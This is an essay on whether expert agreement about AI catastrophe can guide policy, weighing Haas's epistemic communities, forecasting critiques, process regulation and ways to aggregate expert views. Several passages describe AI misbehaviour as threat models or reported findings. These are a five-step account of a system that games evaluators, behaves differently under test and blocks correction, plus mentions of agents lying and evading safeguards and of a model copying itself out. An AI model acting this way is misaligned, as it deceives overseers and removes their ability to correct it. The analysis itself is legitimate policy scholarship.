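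In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) reads Haas as treating shared causal beliefs and standards of validity as essential, because a group without them would lose its authority as a source of advice. But Cross reports that Dunlop had earlier objected that Haas's framework leaves unclear which of the four shared elements best explains what a community wants. Dunlop also warns that Haas's major study, on pollution control in the Mediterranean, is an extreme case of expert influence.

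The requirement is also partly a matter of definition. Haas classed groups that share values but not causal beliefs as interest groups or social movements, and under his scheme the people who hold the thin consensus belong with them. They could still get their way, as such groups often do, but their influence would have to come from something other than explanation, such as their prestige, their numbers or public alarm.

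### Advice in the form of a probability

Many warnings about AI fit badly with Haas's description of the information that officials need. He wrote that this information consists of descriptions of social or physical processes, how these affect other processes, and what is likely to follow from particular actions, not guesses about other actors' intentions or the probability of discrete events.

Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, which is the probability of a discrete event. Suppose two experts each give a minister a figure of 10%. One expects terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon, and the other expects a company to lose control of its system. If identity checks on customers would halve the risk of misuse, the first expert should lower her estimate to 5%, while the second expert's should stay at 10%. The minister could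 not learn of this difference from the two original figures, because they are the same.

Haas acknowledged that officials may want probabilities to judge how serious a situation is, but they can also use them as an excuse to wait. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years would work well as an excuse, because it leaves a 90% chance that the catastrophe does not happen in that time, and most ministers will have left office by then.

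Governments sometimes act on the probability of a single event. A city may build a flood barrier because forecasters put the chance of a severe flood at 1% a year. Engineers already agree on how the water would reach the city and how high the barrier must be, so the city mainly needs to know the probability. Governments have several estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but no agreed account of how one would happen or what would prevent it.

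Haas also contrasts probabilities with processes too sharply. An expert might say that the chance of catastrophe is 10% under present policy, and 6% if an independent body had to test every powerful model before release. The difference of four percentage points describes the likely consequence of an action, which is what Haas thought officials needed. In the notation of the threshold formula, p is 0.1 and e is 0.4, because the tests remove two-fifths of the risk. His remark is therefore a much stronger objection to a single unconditional probability than to estimates that compare policies.

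But to arrive at 6%, the expert needs a view of how catastrophe would happen and how tests would prevent it. Experts who all put the risk at 10% under present policy might put it anywhere from 2% to 10% with the tests in place. The spread would be a fair sign of how much they disagree about causes.

Even an unconditional probability of catastrophe, such as 10%, can alarm a government enough that it asks what to do. If the experts who alarmed it can't agree on an answer, it will probably turn to someone who has one ready. That might be a small group of researchers with a detailed threat model, a company with a product to protect, or a defence ministry that wants more money. Experts who agree only that catastrophe is plausible could therefore increase the influence of people who don't share their view.

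### When experts disagree about causes

Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into rival factions, politics tends to settle an issue more than its technical merits do. Officials can pick the experts who support what they already want. In Dunlop's research on growth hormones for livestock and on rbST, a hormone that increases milk production in cows, expert communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and the two sides used these interpretations to justify different policies. Dunlop also cites Jeremy Youde's study of health policy in South Africa, where two rival communities understood AIDS in fundamentally different ways and recommended radically different responses.

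Cross suggests that any one expert community will find it harder to succeed if several put forward conflicting evidence. This describes the dispute between worried experts and sceptics better than disputes among worried experts. The main AI threat models are compatible, so experts who favour different ones need not contradict each other. A government that hears several compatible warnings doesn't have to decide which is true, but it can still act only on the one that suits it. For example, it might restrict foreigners' access to its best models to prevent misuse, but ignore the warning about a race between states.

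Cross gives a historical example of agreement about causes ending a stalemate. Nineteenth-century scientists could not agree whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera, though nobody doubted that it killed people. They reached a consensus in the late 1890s, and governments could then adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. The sequence fits Haas's theory well, although other changes in those years may have helped. But consensus is not always enough. Haas noted that governments have reacted differently to evidence on which specialists agreed, and cited studies of how the United States, Britain and Canada regulated pesticides.

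Experts who never agree on causes might still bargain. In *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, a commentary in the same journal issue as Haas's essay, Sebenius (1992) complained that the theory of epistemic communities had almost no account of bargaining, even though experts ultimately exercise their influence through it. He described a community as a natural coalition of "believers" that tries to grow until it is large enough to win. On this view, experts with different threat models could trade support. Those who fear misuse might back limits on training in return for support on identity checks.

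Such trades would weaken the experts' authority. Cross holds that experts lose their standing with officials if their policy goals come from anything other than their expertise. Haas thought members of a community stick together partly because they are reluctant to invoke policies based on explanations they reject. Researchers who endorsed measures they thought useless to win votes for other measures would be acting as politicians, and officials would have less reason to defer to them.

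Sebenius also points out that people with different forecasts can both gain from a deal whose terms depend on what happens. Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic are negotiating over a pause in training that would mean a loss of 10 units. The worried expert thinks there is a 60% chance that some model will copy itself to outside computers during a test in the next two years. The sceptic puts the chance at 5%. They could agree to pause only if a model does this. The sceptic then expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units instead of 10, and the worried expert thinks the pause will probably go ahead.

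But both must accept that self-copying is a sign of danger and that a pause would help. An expert who mainly fears terrorists would want a different trigger. Such deals work much better when experts disagree about probabilities than when they disagree about causes.

Cross puts more weight on relationships among the experts. In her view, epistemic communities vary in strength, and the most cohesive are likely to be the most persuasive, partly because a group that presents a single position seems more legitimate. Cohesion comes from competitive selection, shared training, frequent meetings, common professional norms and a sense of common identity. It can help a group overcome substantive disagreements. For example, when senior EU military officials have firm instructions from their governments that conflict with an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send their deputies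 to read the instructions out.

If Cross is right, AI researchers might reach a shared account of causes by working together for long enough. Many have similar technical training and attend the same conferences, but many also work for competing companies or in rival countries, which makes frank discussion harder. Cross offers the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for future research. Cohesion could also make a group persuasive when it is wrong.

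### How much agreement about causes is enough

Experts don't have to agree about everything to influence policy. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that the American experts whose ideas shaped the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles were several factions united against various intellectual and political rivals. However, they had developed causal theories about nuclear war, so the case does not show that factions can succeed without such theories.

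Causal beliefs don't have to be certain, either. Haas treated knowledge as accepted belief, which may turn out to be wrong, and he expected members of a community to debate intensely as new information arrived. One test he proposed for membership was whether people's models share the same key variables and the equations that connect them. Two AI researchers might agree that human feedback teaches systems to please their evaluators, that more capable systems deceive evaluators more easily, and that independent tests catch some of the deception. By a similar standard, they would share causal beliefs even if one put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 40%. Researchers can also lack shared causal beliefs when they give the same probability, as when two of them say 10% for unrelated reasons. Surveys that collect only probabilities can therefore make experts look closer to a thick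 consensus, or further from one, than they are.

In later work on environmental governance, Haas focused on what he called usable knowledge, a limited notion of truth, and on the political and institutional channels through which officials come to apply it. Experts could presumably provide such knowledge while still disagreeing about many things, as long as they agreed on something officials could act on.

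### Whether the lack of an alignment method is a causal belief

The premise that no reliable alignment method exists is closer to a causal belief than the other premise of the thin consensus, because it concerns what present training methods can and cannot do. It rules out policies that depend on such a method. For example, a legislature that accepted the premise should not let a company put an AI system in charge of a power grid merely because the company had trained the system to be safe. The premise also gives governments a reason to fund alignment research, but not a reason to prefer one line of research to another.

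Agreement that no alignment method exists leaves out how the harm would happen. Doctors facing a new infection might all agree that no vaccine exists. That would rule out vaccination for the time being, but a health minister would still need to know how the infection spreads to decide whether to close schools, treat the water or kill mosquitoes. Likewise, a government can't decide whether to confine AI systems, monitor them, restrict their uses or stop companies from building them just by knowing that there is no alignment method. The choice depends on how a misaligned system would cause harm and which of these measures would prevent it.

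Researchers who agree on why alignment fails can offer policymakers more than those who agree only that catastrophe is plausible. In the coin experiment, the agent learned to go to a particular place because the coin had always been there during training. Anyone who accepts this explanation can infer that testers should vary the conditions, since a test that resembled the training would miss the fault. But the explanation concerns training, and many further steps separate an agent that goes to the wrong place from a catastrophe. Experts who accept the explanation may still disagree about most of those steps.

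### A smaller community inside the larger one

The theory doesn't require hundreds of people to share an account of causes. Haas noted that the communities in his special issue were relatively small. A small group with a detailed threat model could therefore guide policy, and the much larger group that agrees only that AI catastrophe is plausible could raise the alarm.

Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 ethnography describes a close-knit AI safety community, but doesn't show that its members share the four elements in Haas's definition. Like many writers, they use "epistemic community" in a different sense. Dunlop counted 638 works that had cited Haas's essay by 2011, and found that writers more often apply the term to any group of experts giving policy advice than look for the four shared elements.

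Ahmed and her colleagues study how a community produces knowledge. According to the abstract of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they looked at four areas: online community-building through careers advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. This argument concerns how beliefs form and spread, and it leaves open whether the members agree on how catastrophe would happen.

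The research suggests that the community is partly institutionalised, since its members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who takes their advice could easily mistake it for the view of AI researchers in general.

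## The case that expert worry is too weak a basis for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people should not defer at all to the AI safety community's views on AI safety. They cite the ethnography by Ahmed and her colleagues, and describe the median member's position as highly contested and "rather alarmist". But their main objection applies to any expert. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is reliable enough for a government to act on.

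They don't mind academics making such forecasts or companies using them, and they accept that forecasts could in theory become reliable. But they worry that a figure like 10% looks like the result of a calculation when it may be a guess. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence before taking the number seriously.

### Three ways to justify a probability

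According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Inductive estimates use past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers (the reference class). The estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which records the insurer uses, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. There are no such records for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters can't learn from these cases whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are forecasters' main uncertainties.

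Deductive estimates use a model of how something works. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has witnessed one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can extrapolate to large ones because they know how an asteroid's size relates to how often such asteroids arrive. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid impact is purely physical, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it equals the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people could control the resulting AI.

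Experts who shared an account of causes, as Haas required, would have the start of a model. But to deduce a probability, they would still need a number for each step, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more than Haas did.

A forecaster with neither past cases nor a model can give only a subjective estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence about such estimates from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, which they regard as the best exercise of its kind. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

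| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found only the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

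The tournament is almost four years old and estimates may have moved since, but their spread shows that disagreement about the probability is a bigger obstacle to expensive measures than to cheap ones. The illustrative measure discussed earlier had a threshold of 2%, so the median AI expert should support it and the median superforecaster should oppose it. If it cost a tenth as much, the threshold would drop to 0.2%, and both should support it, as should the AI expert at the 25th percentile. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that all the estimates may be too high, including the superforecasters'.

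### Whether a track record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect that experts and forecasters exaggerate AI risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nothing similar would expose a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers.

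They support this with a thought experiment. One forecaster, F, always gives the true probability of an event. Another, G, does the same but never goes below a minimum ε, here 0.01, so she overstates any probability smaller than that. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F has an advantage only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is of order ε. Averaged over all events, it is of order ε². Luck makes an average score over N events vary by about √(0.1/N), and F's advantage can be detected only when this variation is much smaller than ε². N must therefore be of order 1/ε⁴, or about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common measure, N must be of order 1/ε⁶, or about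 a trillion.

The result of the calculation depends on mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events that each have a real chance of one in a million. By his estimates, about ten should happen, and the probability that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 23,000. Almost certainly none will happen, and his error will be obvious. People can therefore detect exaggerated fears by collecting enough forecasts of rare events, but skill at predicting bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over to predicting what a superintelligent machine would do.

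The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who call an event impossible if it then happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but set those reasons aside because they think people who want restrictions must justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to make a case, but it means their argument gives governments little reason to believe the risk is low.

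### What a government owes the people who bear the costs

A government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that a government may not restrict its citizens on the strength of disputed beliefs which those citizens could reasonably refuse to share. Their example is a restriction on open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. The burden would fall mostly on people and companies that stand to gain from open models, and they could fairly ask for a better reason than that experts put the risk at 10%.

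This objection applies even if the forecast is right. A forecaster might have excellent intuition but be unable to explain it, and a government that followed her would still owe its citizens reasons.

The principle is harder to apply when one person's freedom may endanger others. A company that releases a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never accepted, and a government that allows the release owes them a justification as well. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the dispute is about whether the model is dangerous. But then their conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof, and defenders of the precautionary principle would assign it differently.

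Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader of their essay objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The two authors had already promised to defend the claim, and they did so in 2025.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies, such as electricity. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next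 decade is different, because no measurement now could settle whether a war will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt misalignment would lead to catastrophe because organisations test a technology on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor instead imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

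A system that behaved well only until it had enough power to misbehave would be harder to catch. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look for signs of it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. This weakens the argument that bad systems fail early but doesn't refute it, because organisations also learn from how a system performs in everyday work.

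Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to keep disagreeing because the two camps have different worldviews. They therefore want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind those policies turn out to be false. They reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that if thousands of applications relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s, for example, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

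Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Many of the protections lie outside the AI model. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, better email filters and browser protections help no matter which model the criminals used. Some forms of resilience involve trade-offs. Making open models widely available, for instance, strengthens defenders but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

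They returned to the subject in 2026, after the writer Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight Institute, lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who would not directly cause the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking, as an emergency order does. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. This allows precaution but sets a higher standard of proof than its defenders usually accept.

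Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical argument in 2026 is that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restrictions provide only a short delay. They compare AI's ability to find security flaws with that of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and are free to download, yet they became important tools for defenders. But in the internet's early days, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

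They also admit that governments have so far invested little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a serious weakness in the proposal for a legislator, who has to compare the restrictions her government could impose with the resilience it would actually build. Resilience also helps less against the worst outcomes. A country can recover from an attack on its hospitals, but people who fear losing control of AI doubt that anyone would survive that.

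### Conservative norms of evidence

Some people who are very worried about AI accept part of the sceptics' case. Ajeya Cotra, who has written about AI risk for years, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger. But Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, says she had more sympathy for their 2024 essay than most people who share her concern. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Scientists likewise exclude many arguments that a perfectly rational person would consider, so they reach the truth slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and by Cotra's reckoning a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form.

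She defends these norms because people have biases and conflicts of interest, and because compliance with rules such as peer review is easier to check than a person's honesty. She thinks that if governments began to act on speculative arguments, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

But she also believes that for AI the same norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in a randomised trial that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because developers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, so as not to risk doing their usual work without AI.

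Cotra still thinks a real scientific consensus could form in time to support serious technical standards. Rapid progress makes AI hard to study, but it also gives researchers more material. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop. Developers have since done all three, and the public has seen thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

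This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of lasting disagreement. The tournament supports their view, since months of argument changed few minds. But its participants in 2022 had little new evidence to argue about, and Cotra is counting on evidence from systems that did not exist then. Her hope seems reasonable for questions about how AI systems behave, but it is less convincing for questions about how governments and rival companies would respond to a dangerous system, because experiments on models can't answer those.

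Members of the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, made a similar distinction at an event in New York on 21 September 2026. A reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, complained that people talk as if either killer robots are coming or nothing much matters. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the second. He added that anyone who shouts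 invites others to shout back.

These remarks are a criticism of how people express their worry, and don't imply that the danger is small. In a July interview with UN News, carried by allAfrica, Ressa had said that the risks were real and "the cost of waiting is rising". When the panel released its preliminary report that month, Bengio said in a UN statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable. On his distinction, the lack of a reliable alignment method is probably something scientists know, whereas catastrophe is something they extrapolate. If so, a government could rely on the first premise of the thin consensus with more confidence than on the second.

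### Rules that produce evidence

In their report, Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This description is neutral enough that Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the disclaimer says the report doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views. The report makes no policy recommendations.

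In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger, the computer scientist who helped push for the one-sentence letter of 2023, think that governments could partly escape the dilemma. They value evidence, but they argue that a very high standard of proof favours doing nothing, because it makes governments neglect dangers that are hard to study. An accident without precedent leaves no data until it happens. They note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that this record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

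Much of the relevant evidence also belongs to companies that have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the episode. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, since an opponent in court could use the documents. Governments that wait for evidence are therefore relying partly on companies to disclose information that could be used against them.

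Casper and his co-authors add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, most famously over tobacco. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". But tobacco and fossil fuels come to mind because their dangers turned out to be real, and a fair test of the historical argument would include alarms that proved false. The history shows that a demand for proof can be insincere, but not whether it is mistaken in the case of AI.

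Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation of AI, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules can reduce the ignorance. They list 15 goals for process regulation, none of which requires agreement about which risk matters most. These include making developers register their most powerful models, report on risk assessments and serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down.

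They expect two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that paperwork burdens developers far less than a ban would, and that leading companies have already promised to do much of the work. The second is that the information might lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers. That answer is convincing as long as the rules stay close to paperwork. A requirement that an outside body examine every powerful model could become a licence in practice if a government barred release until the examiner was satisfied.

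Casper and his co-authors count Narayanan and Kapoor among the writers who want policymakers to hold back, but the two sides have since converged on this kind of rule. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends "evidence-seeking policies", transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also concludes that reporting by leading developers would greatly help research. The remaining dispute is whether governments should restrict the development or release of AI before better evidence arrives.

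### Offering a mechanism instead of a number

An expert could respond to the sceptics by leaving out the probability and explaining how the catastrophe would happen. One possible account has five steps:

1. Training with human feedback rewards a system for convincing its evaluators.
2. The system learns to recognise tests and behaves better in them than in real use.
3. Its developer relies on the tests and gives it wide access to important computers.
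4. The system uses that access to prevent anyone from correcting it.
5. Nobody regains control before the damage becomes catastrophic.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to probability estimates don't apply to this account. Researchers can check whether models recognise tests without finding a reference class for extinction, and an official can judge the argument without the expert's forecasting record. People burdened by a policy also get reasons they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability for their own claim that restrictions would backfire; they explain how leaks and shared flaws would cause trouble. They therefore can't consistently reject a worried expert's account for lacking a probability, though they can dispute its steps.

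Their objection still has some force because a plausible account can be improbable. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is about 3%. A reasonable person might call every step plausible in either case, but a government considering a worldwide ban would need to know which figure was closer to the truth. Even if this route to catastrophe is improbable, catastrophe itself may not be, since there may be many other routes.

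Mechanisms are also easy to invent. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament suggested that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. An account deserves more weight when experiments support some of its steps. Bengio and colleagues report evidence for the first step above and part of the second, but the later steps are mostly extrapolation. This evidence seems enough to justify requiring developers to report their test results. It is a weaker basis for stopping them from building a model, because the people who would lose out could reasonably reject the last three steps.

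The objection is most damaging to experts who agree only that catastrophe is plausible, because they can't all give sceptics the same account of how it would happen. To explain a costly restriction, a government would have to say how it expected the harm to happen. It could then cite only the experts who accepted that explanation, not everyone who had signed a statement of concern.

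## The case that thin agreement supports some measures and not others

A government doesn't always need a single explanation of how AI would cause a catastrophe. If experts who fear different catastrophes all favour the same measure, the government can cite all of them in support of it. People who take this position think the thin consensus can justify only the measures that every group of worried experts would back.

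### Agreeing on what to do

Agreements of this kind are common in law. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstract question, they turn to a more particular one. Two judges might both rule that the police need a warrant to search a phone, one because she thinks privacy is a basic right and the other because he thinks warrants make the police more careful. The court can decide without either judge persuading the other. Sunstein thought this habit helped keep divided societies stable.

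Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, added that people can agree on an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires in practice. The thin consensus on AI is an agreement of this kind, but a legislator voting on a bill needs agreement about a specific measure. Experts who agree that AI catastrophe is plausible may or may not agree on any specific measure, so she has to check whether they agree on each one.

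In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that AI policy experts deliberately look for agreement on particular policies. They were addressing a different split, between people worried about harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more capable future systems. They recommend an incompletely theorised agreement when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both camps could support rules on military AI or norms that make researchers consider misuse before they publish. Both could also support measures against AI-generated disinformation, since a public that can tell what is true matters to people who fear for the next election and to people who fear superintelligence.

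Stix and Maas hoped that the two camps would have more influence if they acted together, because policymakers might otherwise treat them as rival interest groups. Haas would probably have called them a coalition, because they would share a policy without sharing the causal beliefs behind it.

They acknowledged that thin agreement has drawbacks. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and a change in the technology may split the parties without warning. People who settle quickly on one policy may also stop talking before they discover a better one. And anyone who proposes such an agreement assumes that the problem is urgent and the dispute intractable, which others may deny.

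Stix and Maas most wanted to avoid agreement on something vague. If experts agree that developers should ensure "responsible AI development", they have hidden their disagreement without producing a policy. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be specific enough to count as a policy.

Another difficulty is that experts with different threat models often disagree about what a measure will do, whereas judges who disagree about principles usually agree about what their ruling will do. Experts can therefore seem to agree on a proposal until each of them works out its effects.

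### When a majority rejects every route

Experts can agree that AI catastrophe is plausible even if most of them reject every particular account of how it would happen. This is an example of the discursive dilemma, which scholars first studied in courts. In a common version, which appears in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges might vote as follows:

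| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's answers contradict one another, so the verdict depends on how the court votes. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) distinguishes a premise-based vote, which makes the defendant liable, from a conclusion-based vote, which clears him.

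A better voting rule would not fully solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no rule can always give a group a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for any consistent views the members might hold, count every member equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question.

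Now suppose three experts on AI each accept one threat model and reject the other two as far-fetched.

| | Loss of control plausible? | Misuse plausible? | Race between states plausible? | Some route plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Expert 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Expert 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

If a minister asks this panel to vote on each of the three routes, it will say each time that the route isn't plausible, and she may conclude that there is nothing to fear. If she asks only whether some route is plausible, the panel will unanimously say yes, but it won't be able to give her an explanation that most of its members accept. A sceptic and a campaigner could therefore both quote the panel's votes truthfully to support opposite conclusions.

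Unlike these three, many real experts accept more than one threat model. A panel can also average its members' probabilities instead of voting. If each expert gives her own route a 10% chance and the others none, the averages are about 3.3% for each route and 10% for catastrophe by some route, which are consistent because the three routes add up to the total.

Another solution is to publish the disagreement. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wants a leading AI conference to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel's authors discuss a question until they agree, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty and may set out alternative interpretations. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that seeking consensus can lead such reports to play down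 extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus report on AI might leave out the subject of the 2023 letter.

These methods help a panel describe the danger consistently. But the minister still has to choose a measure, and the experts' explanations of what causes the danger may support opposite choices.

### Three groups and three measures

Suppose worried experts form three groups of equal size. Group A fears loss of control, Group B fears misuse, and Group C fears a race between states. All three put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and the loss at 1,000, which gives an expected loss of 100 if governments do nothing. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 10, minus its cost.

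The groups consider three measures. Outside testing of powerful models and mandatory incident reporting together cost 2. A ban on releasing the weights (parameters) of top models costs 10. A pause in training the largest models, which binds only the country that adopts it, costs 20. The table shows the share of risk each group thinks a measure would remove, followed by the net gain. The numbers are illustrative.

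| Measure | Group A (loss of control) | Group B (misuse) | Group C (race) | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting (cost 2) | 10%, +8 | 10%, +8 | 5%, +3 | +6.3 |
| Ban on releasing weights (cost 10) | 5%, −5 | 40%, +30 | −10%, −20 | +1.7 |
| Training pause (cost 20) | 50%, +30 | 10%, −10 | −10%, −30 | −3.3 |

Group A values testing because it might reveal that a model deceives its evaluators, and Group B values it because it might reveal that a model can help design a weapon. Group C expects less from testing because tests don't make rival states trust each other. Incident reports, however, could alert those states to a shared danger.

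The weights ban is much like the secrecy law considered earlier, which helps mainly against misuse and could make rival states more suspicious. Group A wants the pause so that alignment researchers have more time, whereas Group C thinks a rival would use that time to catch up, making the race closer and more dangerous.

Testing and reporting is the only robust measure, meaning that it is worth doing under every threat model the experts hold. All three groups could recommend it together, and each could honestly explain why.

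A government might instead average the groups' estimates. Testing then scores highest, but the weights ban also scores above zero, at 1.7, even though two of the three groups oppose it. A government that considers the three groups equally likely to be right should expect the ban to be slightly better than doing nothing.

But small changes could reverse that result. The average would be negative if Group B thought the ban would remove 34% of the risk instead of 40%, or if the government gave Group B less than about 29% of the weight and split the rest evenly. A group's weight may depend on little more than whom the government invited. Support for testing is much less sensitive to such changes. All three groups would still favour it if each halved its estimate of how much risk testing removes.

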